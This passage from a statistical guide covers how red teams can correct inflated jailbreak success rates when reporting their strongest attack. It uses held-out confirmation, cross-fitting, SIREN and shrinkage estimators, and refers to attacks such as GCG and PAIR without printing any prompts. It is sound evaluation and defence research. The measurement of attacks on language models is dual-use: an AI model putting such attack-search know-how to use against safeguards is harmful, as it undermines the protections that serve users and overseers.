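A simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 10, did about as well in the experiments with real models, with an average FDR of 1%. It limits the error for each hypothesis separately, so its FDR depends on how many hypotheses are true. If only five of 100 are true, the 95 false ones could produce up to 9.5 false findings on average, nearly twice the number of real patterns. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the rule exceeded the FDR target. A well-defended system probably has few real weaknesses, so a red team testing one has a greater need for a guaranteed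 limit on the FDR.

Nobody knows yet whether the same error rates apply to searches for harmful behaviour. Judging harm is also harder than counting words. If a judge regularly mistakes one kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, it will make the same mistake on the 100 new queries, so a false pattern will appear to replicate.

### Why the top entry can still be too high

A list of strategies can have a low FDR even if the rate reported for its top entry is inflated. In case A, all 20 strategies have a true rate of 30%. If the claim for each strategy is "above 10%", all 20 claims are true and the FDR is zero, but the highest measured rate averages 38.6%. The FDR measures the share of claims that are false, and a claim can be true even if the rate reported with it is badly inflated.

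Controlling the false coverage rate doesn't make the top strategy's interval reliable. If the team reports all 20 strategies, it can use ordinary 90% intervals, and on average only two will miss the true rate. But the top strategy's interval misses whenever at least one of the 20 measured rates is more than 1.64 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Morrison and Simon found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 estimates whose true values were all zero. Ordinary 90% intervals missed the true value for nearly all of the 65 most extreme estimates and almost always contained it for estimates near the middle. Intervals that controlled the false coverage rate also missed most often for the most extreme estimates.

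Morrison and Simon therefore set a separate requirement for each rank. The interval for the top-ranked strategy should contain that strategy's true rate in 90% of tests, whichever strategy that is. In case A, the highest of the 20 measured rates is between 1.08 and 2.80 standard errors too high in 90% of tests. Subtracting these errors from a top score of 38.6% gives an interval from about 26% to 34%. This interval contains the true rate of 30% but not the measured rate, and it is about half as wide as the ordinary interval.

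A real team doesn't know how far the top score tends to overshoot, so Morrison and Simon estimate the overshoot with a bootstrap. They simulate many new tests using estimates in place of the unknown true values, rank the results each time, and record how far the score at each rank exceeds the value that produced it. In most of their simulations, coverage was close to the target at every rank. It fell short for a small group of estimates when most true values were zero and a few were larger. A red team might expect this pattern of true values if only a few of its strategies work.

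## Confirming the strongest attack on fresh data

Bootstraps and corrected intervals estimate how much luck raised the strongest attack's measured rate from the same results used to select it. Held-out confirmation avoids this. The team picks its strongest attack, measures it again on data that played no part in the choice, and reports the new rate. In the searches by Madras and colleagues, the evidence used in e-BH also came from queries made after the search.

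### Why the new rate is unbiased

Let w be the strategy that won the first test, and let q̂_w be its success rate on a new set of requests. The new requests can't have influenced the choice of w, so for the purposes of the second test w is just one strategy, picked in advance. Its new rate is right on average:

E[q̂_w | w] = p_w

This is true for every strategy that could have won, so it is also true on average across them. The argument doesn't depend on how many strategies the team tried, how correlated they were, or whether anyone kept a record of the abandoned ones. In case B, with 20 strategies of varying strength, the winner's first score averages 52.0%, but its score on new requests averages 48.3%, the same as its true rate.

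Ordinary intervals and tests are also valid on fresh data. Suppose the strongest of 20 strategies succeeded on 51 of 100 requests. After a Bonferroni correction, that result would not support the claim that its true success rate is above 40%. If the true rate is 47.5%, a test on 385 new requests has about a 90% chance of supporting the claim at the 0.05 level, with no correction.

The figure of 385 comes from the formula for a 95% interval that extends a distance d to each side:

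n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a rate near 50% with an interval of plus or minus 5 points, the team needs 385 requests. At a rate of 30%, it needs 323. At a rate of 50%, an interval of plus or minus 3 points requires 1,068 requests, and plus or minus 10 points requires 97. If the requests come in groups of five variations on one idea, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 1.4 and the team needs about 540 requests instead of 385.

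### What confirmation costs

Confirming the winner takes relatively few model calls, because only one strategy has to run again. In case B, the search took 2,000 runs, and confirming the winner on 385 requests adds 385 more. Good requests are often harder to get than model calls. A team that has only 200 requests and can't write more has to divide them between choosing a strategy and measuring how well it works.

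The table shows the effect of different divisions, assuming independent errors. The second column is for a choice between two strategies with true rates of 50% and 45%. The third is for a choice among 20 strategies that vary as in case B.

| Requests for choosing | Chance of picking the better of two | Winner's average true rate (of 20) | Requests left for measuring | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
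| 50 | 69% | 47.0% | 150 | ±8 points |
| 100 | 76% | 48.3% | 100 | ±10 points |
| 150 | 81% | 48.9% | 50 | ±14 points |
| 200 | 84% | 49.2% | 0 | none |

Choosing a strong attack takes fewer requests than measuring its success rate precisely. If the team selects with only half its requests, it is noticeably more likely to pick the worse of two closely matched attacks. But because those attacks have similar success rates, the average true rate of the selected attack falls by less than a percentage point.

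With very small samples, the loss can be worse. Hu and Tang tested a rule for their self-improvement loops that picked the best rewrite on eight questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on another eight. The final instructions were on average 1.6 points less accurate than those from loops that used all 16 questions to choose. That difference is small enough to be chance, but in one of the four settings the loss was 6.4 points.

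Using fresh questions only to measure the result worked better. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had run. The fresh scores removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was sampling noise, still about as large as a typical gain.

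Adding the original 100 results to those from the 385 new requests would narrow the interval by about 11%, but it would also bring back 0.7 points of the 3.5-point bias.

### What has to be fresh

Using new requests matters most, because a second run on the same requests removes only the bias from luck in the model's responses. Suppose 20 strategies all have a true success rate of 30%, and each works 60% of the time on its own random half of all requests and never on the other half. About 43% of the variance in a measured rate then comes from which requests were in the test. The winner's first score is 8.6 points too high on average, and a second score on the same requests is still 3.7 points too high.

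Collecting more responses before choosing doesn't help with this. If the team averages five runs per strategy, the winner's first score is only 6.3 points too high, but 5.0 of those points survive a repeat on the same requests. With most of the luck in the responses averaged out, the winner is more often the strategy that this particular set of requests happens to suit. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, give a formula for how much of the error survives. If the choice used J runs per strategy, and two runs of the same strategy have correlated errors with correlation ρ, the surviving share is

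Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.43 this is 43% for one run and 79% for five.

The responses have to be new as well, which fresh requests normally guarantee.

Retesting a strategy on new requests and responses may not remove the judge's errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges in most such tools flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. If the winning strategy's true success rate is 10%, such a judge would report 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%, however many new requests were tested. Only a quarter of the flagged responses would be real successes.

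A search makes this worse because it favours strategies that trigger the judge's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a similar problem in another field. Analysts often choose a policy, such as a rule for assigning treatments, and then estimate its benefit with a statistical model fitted to past data. The paper shows that this estimate can be far too high even if the model is accurate and the analysts split their data.

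If the judge guided the search, people, or a judge that the search never used, should review the confirmation's successes. In the example, 385 new requests would produce about 139 flagged responses, few enough to read them all. Reviewers should also read some unflagged responses, in case the judge missed successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six metrics, including the share of vulnerabilities that the team can trigger again in independent trials and the false positive rate from an expert audit of a sample.

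### Frozen strategies and repeated searches

The team can easily confirm a reusable strategy, such as a fixed template, by freezing its wording, settings and number of attempts and running it on the new requests. The same method works for strategies developed on one set of requests but usable on any other, such as a single string of characters that the attacker adds to every request.

Some attacks, such as GCG and PAIR, search for a separate prompt for each request. The strategy being tested is that search, so the team has to repeat all of it on every new request, with the same budget and stopping rule. Replaying the old prompts on the old requests would show only whether those prompts still work.

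Repeating a search can take a lot of computation. In the GCG experiments described earlier, each search took about as much as generating 23,000 responses. Confirming that attack on 385 requests would take as much as generating almost 9 million responses, so a team might settle for 97 requests and an interval of plus or minus 10 points.

What counts as a success depends on the claim. A harmful answer at any point in the search counts if the claim is that an attacker with this budget gets at least one. To claim that the search produces prompts that work, the team has to send each final prompt again, because the search may have stopped at a response that was harmful only by chance.

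Some automated attackers also keep notes on what has worked and use them on later requests. The team should save a copy of the notes when the search ends and start every new request from that copy. Otherwise the attacker keeps improving during the confirmation, and the measured rate is no longer the rate for the strategy that won.

### One split, many splits and cross-fitting

A team with a single set of requests can split it at random, choose the strongest strategy on one part, and measure that strategy's success rate on the other. This estimates the true success rate of the specific strategy chosen on the first part.

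In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used such splits to measure the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks of language models. They split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half, and scored them on the other. The average gap between the two halves was 2.38 points for the top model and between 1.1 and 1.4 points for the models in second to fifth place. A full benchmark has twice as many questions, which would reduce the top model's gap to about 1.7 points. The researchers point out that the held-out half is noisy too, so a single split is weak evidence about any one model.

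Splitting also wastes data, because each half is used only to choose the strongest attack or only to measure it. Cross-fitting uses both halves for both purposes. The team chooses on the first half and measures on the second, then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results. Berman and colleagues found this the best way to reduce bias when the options are nearly equal, though it did not have the smallest typical error.

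The average may not describe any particular attack. If strategy A wins on the first half of the requests and succeeds on 44% of the second, while strategy B wins on the second half and succeeds on 50% of the first, the cross-fitted figure is 47%, which is neither strategy's rate. Cross-fitting estimates the average success rate of a strategy chosen using half the requests. In the example above, with 200 requests, that rate is 48.3%, slightly less than the 49.2% for a strategy chosen using all 200.

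Repeating the procedure with many random splits estimates the same quantity and makes the result depend less on any one split. But ten splits of the same 200 requests are not independent tests. If a team treats them as independent when it calculates an interval from the spread between splits, it can't trust the interval's width.

An exactly unbiased estimate generally requires data that was not used in the selection. Shah and Li consider a table with K independent scores for each candidate. They prove that, without further assumptions about the scores, such an estimate exists when the choice is based on fewer than K scores, but not when it uses all K. One additional score for the winner is enough to provide an unbiased estimate, although a very noisy one.

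Shah and Li also show that removing the bias can increase the typical error. Their method holds out one score per candidate, chooses a winner using the rest, measures the winner on its held-out score, and repeats this until every score has been held out once. For two equally good candidates with ten normally distributed scores each, the method's mean squared error is about 70% larger than that of reporting the higher average, which is biased. With 100 scores each, it is more than three times as large. Holding out a fixed share of the scores instead of one can avoid most of this increase in error.

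If a team chooses the strongest strategy using all its requests and then averages that strategy's success rates over the two halves, the procedure resembles cross-fitting but removes none of the selection bias, because the average equals the original rate.

### How SIREN works

SIREN, the method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, applies repeated splits to the results of an automated search. It was designed for prompt searches on ordinary benchmarks, but a red team could use it on a set of attack strategies. It works as follows:

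1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Score the candidates on the held-out half, and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and average the results.
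6. Use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval.

The weights in step 3 come from a softmax function, which Bakshi and colleagues also use to choose a winner partly at random. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), where the team sets the temperature τ in advance. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly.

For each question, the bootstrap in step 6 calculates how much the final estimate would change if that question counted slightly more. A question affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in the scoring half. SIREN measures each question's contribution relative to the average, multiplies it by a random draw from a normal distribution, and adds up the results. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the interval. Within each sum, a question keeps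 the same random number across all ten splits, so the splits aren't treated as independent tests. The bootstrap doesn't require repeating the search.

Softmax weights make the interval more reliable when two candidates are close. If SIREN gave all the weight to the top scorer, a few questions could change which candidate wins, and the bootstrap would miss this uncertainty. In simulations with two candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the top scorer got all the weight, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with softmax weights.

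These weights also mean that SIREN estimates the average performance of a candidate picked at random according to the weights, which can be far below that of the top candidate. The main experiments used a temperature of 1 with scores between 0 and 1. At that setting, two strategies with measured rates of 50% and 30% get weights of 55% and 45%. For the 20 strategies in case B, SIREN's estimate would be about 31%, barely above their plain average of 30%, while the winner's true rate averages 48.3%. A reader who took the 31% for a corrected headline rate would badly underestimate the strongest attack.

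### SIREN's results

The main experiments used math and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They tested eleven open-weight models on each subject with two kinds of prompt search, random search and a tool called DSPy, at four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The table shows how far four ways of reporting the result were from a reference value, in percentage points. The single and repeated splits both gave all the weight to the top scorer on the scoring part.

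| Questions and search | Highest score | Single split | Repeated splits | SIREN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN was also correct about whether the search had improved on the default prompt, compared with 109 for the highest score.

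But the reference value was the target of SIREN's own weighted rule. The other methods estimate the performance of a top scorer, so much of their apparent error comes from the difference in target. When *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. The 0.22 figure understates the winner's curse, though, because this comparison treated the observed scores as the true ones and so didn't count any luck already in them as error.

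A simulation in the same paper avoids both problems by making all candidates equally good, so that every weighting has the same true value. With 50 candidates and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 49.3% of the time and lay entirely above it the rest of the time. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94.4% of the time.

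SIREN describes one completed search, and another search might have found a different shortlist. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated a full search ten times on law questions, using five separate development sets with two random seeds each. The prompts these searches returned averaged 35.2% accuracy on 200 held-out questions. The weighted rule from one of the ten searches scored 34.7% on the same questions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to tell whether one search can represent many.

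### How confirmation can fail

Held-out data can no longer be relied on for an unbiased estimate once a team has used it to make decisions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have prevented this, because the analyst had already used the held-out data to pick the attributes.

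A red team makes the same mistake if its winning attack does badly on the held-out requests and the team then studies which requests it failed on, improves the attack, and tests it on them again. Using new requests for every confirmation avoids this. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out data. It compares a candidate's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training average. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the held-out average with random noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the coin-flip experiment.

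But its proven guarantee needs more data than red teams can collect. For 20 questions, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out requests. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another mechanism, which can check a wider range of hypotheses before publication.

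A simpler safeguard is to have someone outside the team run the confirmation and report only whether the attack passed a threshold set in advance. This helps because, as Dwork and colleagues show, k yes-or-no answers can lead the team to at most 2^k different next attacks. If the team stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "no", so the answers can lead to only one possible next attack at each step. The team then needs to correct only for the number of attempts, for example by testing each of up to five attacks at a level of 0.01.

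Requests that are supposed to be new can also be rewordings of old ones. Suppose a set of 100 requests consists of 20 ideas in five wordings each. A random split into halves will leave about 19 of the 20 ideas on both sides, so a strategy that was lucky with an idea in the first half will probably be lucky with it again in the second. The team should put all the wordings of an idea on the same side. The new requests can also differ too much from the old ones. If the first set was about phishing and the second is about weapons, a lower success rate may reflect the change of subject rather than luck in the first test.

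The attack's success rate may also change if the developer updates the model between the search and the confirmation. It may fall because of a repair or rise because of a new weakness. Teams should therefore record the exact version and settings, and run both tests close together. If a hosted model may have changed without notice, the team can rerun several middle-ranking strategies on the original requests. Nobody picked these for their high scores, so a clear shift in their average rate suggests that the system or the judge has changed.

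Finally, a team disappointed by the winner's new rate may try the runner-up instead. Suppose the top three strategies all have a true rate of 45%, and the team tests each on 100 new requests but reports only the best result. That result will average about 49%, so the winner's curse biases it upward again, this time with three candidates instead of 20. To avoid this, the team should decide before the confirmation how many strategies to include and publish the results for all of them.

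It also helps to know beforehand what range of scores to expect. In case B, a strategy that broke 51 of 100 requests will score between about 34% and 61% on 100 new ones 95% of the time, so a second score of 40% would be no reason to replace the strategy.

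## Shrinkage estimators for attack success rates

A red team with no fresh requests left can still use the results of the other strategies to correct the strongest attack's measured rate. Shrinkage moves each estimate toward the group average, and moves noisier estimates further. In case B, where 20 strategies of varying strength are each tested on 100 requests, it lowers the highest measured rate from 51% to 47.5%. This calculation assumes that the distribution of true rates is known. A real team has to estimate that distribution, which causes most of the method's problems.

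### Why the other strategies matter

The results of the 19 other attacks should change the estimate for the winner because they show how common different true rates are. A strategy that breaks 51 of 100 requests could have a true rate of 47% and some good luck, or a true rate of 55% and some bad luck. The two kinds of luck are about equally likely. But in case B, true rates near 47% are almost four times as common as true rates near 55%, so good luck is the better explanation.

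To find the size of the correction, suppose the true rates have mean M and variance A, and each measured rate adds an independent error with variance σ². The team wants an estimate of the form M + B(p̂ᵢ − M). The B that gives the smallest average squared error is the covariance of the true and measured rates divided by the variance of the measured rates. Since the errors have nothing to do with the true rates, that covariance is simply A, so

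B = A / (A + σ²)

This is the shrinkage factor, the same quantity as h² in Hu and Tang's formula for the bias. In case B it is 100/(100 + 20), or 5/6, so the shrunken estimate keeps five-sixths of the winner's 21-point lead over the average.

The normal version uses one σ² for every strategy, although the standard error depends on the true rate. The beta-binomial version avoids this. If the true rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and a strategy breaks k of n requests, its estimated rate is

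(α + k) / (α + β + n)

With Beta(6,14), this gives the 47.5% calculated earlier for a strategy with 51 breaks in 100. The true rates of strategies with this score follow a Beta(57,63) distribution, so 95% of them lie between about 39% and 56%. The ordinary interval runs from 41% to 61%.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged if each is tested on the same number of requests, but it can reverse the order if the numbers differ. A strategy that succeeds on 14 of 25 requests (56%) gets an estimate of 44%, while one that succeeds on 196 of 400 (49%) gets 48%. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, found such a reversal in infection rates from 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5%. The second-highest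 city was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%, which moved it into first place.

### Estimating the prior from 20 rates

Statisticians call the distribution of true rates the prior. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the same results they later correct. The usual assumption, as the statistician Bradley Efron describes it, is that the true values are independent draws from a hidden prior.

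The average of the 20 measured rates estimates M, and their variance minus the average sampling variance estimates A, as in the earlier calculation for the PAIR templates. If this gives 30% and 100 squared points, the matching Beta distribution has

α + β = M(1 − M)/A − 1 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20

and α is 30% of that, or 6.

Twenty rates give only a rough estimate of A. In case B, the variance of the measured rates is 120 on average, but 95% of the time it falls between about 56 and 207. The table shows how the estimate for a winner with 51 breaks changes with this variance, with the average rate held at 30%.

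| Estimated spread of true rates | α + β | Winner's estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 57 | 43% | 36–51% |
| 10 points (correct) | 20 | 47.5% | 39–56% |
| 13.7 points | 10 | 49% | 40–58% |

All three estimates are below 51%, so even a poor estimate of the spread moves the headline figure in the right direction here. The intervals in the table are calculated as if the estimated prior were exact. Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an approximate adjustment for the normal version, which adds 2/(m − 2) times the square of the correction to the variance Bσ². For the 3.5-point correction in case B, this widens the interval by only 4% with 20 strategies but by 22% with five.

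In case A, where every strategy has a true rate of 30%, the estimated spread is zero or less in more than half of all tests. The team then treats it as zero and gives every strategy the average rate, which is the right answer. Across all case A tests, the winner's estimate is about 1 point too high on average, compared with 8.6 points before shrinkage.

### James and Stein's theorem

Shrinkage doesn't need a prior to justify it. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered several unknown values, each measured once with normal errors of equal size. They proved that for three or more values, shrinking the measurements toward a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. When the team shrinks toward the average of the measurements, it needs at least four, and the factor is

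B̂ = 1 − (m − 3)σ² / S

where S is the sum of the squared distances from the average. For S = 19 × 120, which is typical of case B, this gives 0.85 and an estimate of 47.9% for the winner. Efron and Morris recommend replacing a negative factor with zero.

In the standard illustration, Efron and Morris used the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season. The eight players with the highest early averages all did worse afterwards, as the winner's curse predicts. In the chapter's version of the calculation, shrinkage cut the total squared error by 72%.

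But shrinkage barely improved the estimate for the top player. Roberto Clemente's early average was .400, which was .054 above the .346 he hit over the rest of the season. His shrunken estimate was .294, which was .052 too low. The theorem concerns total error over all the players, so it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for the single strongest attack in a red-team headline.

### Tweedie's formula

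The normal and Beta versions assume a shape for the prior. Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956, does without one. If x is a measured value with a normal error of variance σ², and f(x) is the density of all the measured values, then the average true value behind a measurement of x is

x + σ² × (slope of log f at x)

Where the density is falling, more strategies lie just below x than just above it, and the negative slope lowers the estimate. If f is a normal curve with mean 30 and variance 120, the slope of its logarithm at 51 is −21/120 = −0.175. Multiplying by 20 gives the familiar correction of −3.5 points.

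A team can estimate f from its observed results and doesn't need to estimate the prior, which it can't observe. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version from genetics that estimates a smooth curve by first dividing the range of results into equal intervals. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula as a correction for the largest of many estimates, and *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) credits Efron's paper with showing that the formula works for thousands of parameters at once.

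The correction for the winner depends on the slope of the curve in a region where a test of 20 strategies often has only one data point, so a small red team still has to assume the curve's shape. An automated search with thousands of strategies could estimate the curve, provided it tests each strategy often enough for the errors to be roughly normal.

### When selection needs no further correction

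If the prior is right, the 47.5% estimate needs no further adjustment because the strategy won. The estimate already uses all the data, and the data determine which strategy wins, so learning that this one won adds no information. In case B, strategies that score 51% have an average true rate of 47.5% whether they win or come third, and whether the team tried 20 strategies or 1,000.

The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this in 1994 as a paradox, because other methods require a correction for the number of strategies tried. Senn (2008) showed that the result depends to a disturbing degree on the choice of prior. A team that knows nothing about its strategies might choose a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The winner's estimate is then 52/102, or 51.0%, which leaves the selection bias uncorrected. A more informative prior can also be wrong. If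 a team applies case B's prior to the equally good strategies of case A, the winner's average estimate falls only from 38.6% to 37.2%, still above the true rate of 30%.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that with a fixed prior of this kind, no information passes from one treatment to another. His partial remedy is a hierarchical model, which treats the prior as unknown and puts a distribution on it, called a hyperprior. The other 19 scores can then affect the estimate for the winner, as they do in empirical Bayes. But the shape of the estimated prior is hard to check. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, suggests that confirming a normal prior for drug effects would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of true effects.

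Whether the standard estimate needs an adjustment also depends on how the strategy was selected. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) explains Yekutieli's distinction between two cases. If a team keeps drawing new strategies from the prior and tests each one once, the standard estimate is right for any strategy it selects. If the team draws one strategy and keeps retesting it until the result looks good, the estimate needs an adjustment. Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) develops a correction for cases where the standard estimate fails.

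Suppose a team tests one strategy on new sets of 100 requests until it succeeds on at least 51, then publishes only the last test, in which it succeeded on exactly 51. The ordinary shrinkage estimate is still 47.5%. But any strategy would eventually reach 51, so reaching it is no evidence of strength, and a strong strategy would probably have exceeded it. With case B's prior, the adjusted estimate is about 27%, below the 30% average. A team that kept all the results could avoid this problem by pooling them.

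*Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2022) recommends empirical Bayes for large problems but gives the same warning about repeated sampling with fixed true values. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) also proposes an alternative to the conventional view that Bayesian estimates need no adjustment.

### One exceptional attack

Suppose one of the 20 strategies has a true rate of 80%, while the other 19 are like those in case B. That strategy almost always has the highest measured rate, so the rate has almost no selection bias, but shrinkage still lowers it. The shrunken estimate averages about 76% if the team estimates the prior from all 20 rates, and 72% if it carries over a Beta(6,14) prior from earlier work. Shrinkage therefore makes the system look safer than it is against the attack that matters most.

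Efron's textbook chapter shows the same effect in a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinking the estimates toward zero reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and lowered the total across all ten from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

One repair is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. With a limit of one standard error, the 80% attack cannot fall below 76%, even with the prior from earlier work, and the 3.5-point correction in case B is unaffected. In the baseball data, the same limit raises Clemente's estimate from .294 to .334 and loses only about 10% of the overall gain. But the limit can also make an error worse, as it did for Thurman Munson, who had started the season badly by chance and whose estimate already had the largest error in Efron and Morris's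 analysis.

A heavy-tailed prior limits the correction gradually. Under a normal prior, the correction grows in proportion to the distance from the average. Under a Student t prior, which allows more extreme values, the correction shrinks again for very high scores. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 points, an 80% score would fall by about 1.5 points and a 51% score by two to three. The drawback is a smaller correction for ordinary winners. Twenty rates are also too few to tell which prior is closer to the truth.

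A mixture prior suits a team whose strategies mostly fail while a few work well. For example, it might combine a narrow distribution near 5% with a wide one around 60%. A strategy with a high score then almost certainly belongs to the second group, so its estimated success rate moves toward that group's average instead of the overall average.

### Variants of a few families

When many strategies are variants of the same idea, the average of all strategies may be the wrong value to shrink toward. In the bijection-learning tests on Mistral-7B, for example, shrinking the best rate toward the average of all 36 configurations lowers it only about half as much as shrinking it toward the average of the six that used no code. The gap between those six and the other 30 makes the true rates look much more spread out, which reduces the shrinkage.

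A hierarchical model handles both levels together by assuming that families vary around the overall average and variants vary around their family's average. For example, if case B's variance of 100 consists of 80 between families and 20 within them, with five variants per family and a sampling variance of 20, the model first shrinks the family's measured average toward 30%, keeping 80/(80 + 40/5) = 0.91 of the distance. It then moves the winner halfway toward that shrunken average, because the variance within a family equals the sampling variance.

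| Family's measured average | Family's estimate | Estimate for a winner at 51% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48% | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| 34% | 33.6% | 42.3% |

Without grouping the strategies into families, the winner's estimate would be 47.5% in both rows. A high score from a strong family is more credible than the same score from a weak one. But with 20 strategies in four families, the team has to estimate the variance between families from only four averages, so the hyperprior strongly influences the result.

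When all strategies face the same requests, the team should multiply the sampling variance by 1 − r before subtracting it, as in the formula for the bias, where r is the correlation between the errors. If the team subtracts the full sampling variance, it underestimates the true spread and shrinks the rates too much. With r = 0.43 in case B, it would lower the rate of a winner 21 points above average by almost 4 points instead of about 2.

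### Strategies that grow out of earlier ones

Many red teams develop new strategies from ones that have already worked, so later strategies tend to be better than earlier ones. Suppose ten early strategies have an average true rate of 20% and ten later ones average 40%, with a spread of 5 points within each group. If a late strategy scores 50%, shrinkage should lower its estimated rate to about 45%. If the team pools all 20 strategies, the difference between the groups inflates the estimated spread, and the estimate falls only to about 47%.

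The textbook chapter describes shrinking estimates toward a regression line instead of a single average. In its example, kidney function declines with age, so each person's estimate moves toward the value expected at that age. A red team could likewise shrink each strategy's estimated success rate toward the rate expected for its round of development.

This works only if each round uses fresh requests. Otherwise the later scores are already inflated, and no prior on the true rates can separate this inflation from real progress.

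Leaving out abandoned strategies also distorts the prior. If a team in case B reports only its ten best results, those results average about 39% and lie so close together that most of their variation looks like noise. The winner's estimate then falls to roughly 44%, which is too low.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute developed the most complete toolkit of this kind for AI tests, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It fits hierarchical models, in which results from one group of tasks inform the estimates for others. *HiBayES* recommends this approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where methods based on large samples become unreliable. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The pooled average would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning tasks,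 but the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two groups.

The paper compares its 95% intervals with narrower conventional error bars, but those bars show one standard error. A conventional 95% interval for the coding tasks would be about as wide as the one from the model.

Luettgau and colleagues also state that such models need no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because they estimate everything together. For a winning attack, this holds only if the prior is about right. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between groups favours values around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2 percentage points at a rate of 30%. With thousands of answers, the choice of prior hardly matters. But if a red team used it for the 20 strategies in case B, whose spread is 10 points, the winner's estimate would be roughly 44% instead of 47.5%.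 Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking in advance what results a prior implies, which should reveal the mismatch.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. In estimating how much reasoning effort helps on a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results.

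*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a Bayesian model of whether each attack succeeded, with terms for the target model, language, attack strategy and kind of harm. Such a model shrinks its estimates for the strategies toward each other only if it treats the strategies' effects as draws from a common distribution.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) pools similar test prompts instead of strategies. Its method groups prompts by meaning, assumes one success rate per group, and estimates the number of groups from the data. They tested it on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, with two small models and 25 runs of each combination. The method reduced the average prediction error by 4–73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor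 of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, the plain averages for the two models were 31% and 21%, but the grouped estimates were 26% and 24%.

This method doesn't correct for the winner's curse, because each group has its own flat prior and nothing shrinks a high rate toward the others. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also reports Bayesian averages and intervals, and lets evaluators include earlier evidence in the prior. Doing so could correct a winning attack's rate if the evidence came from similar attacks.

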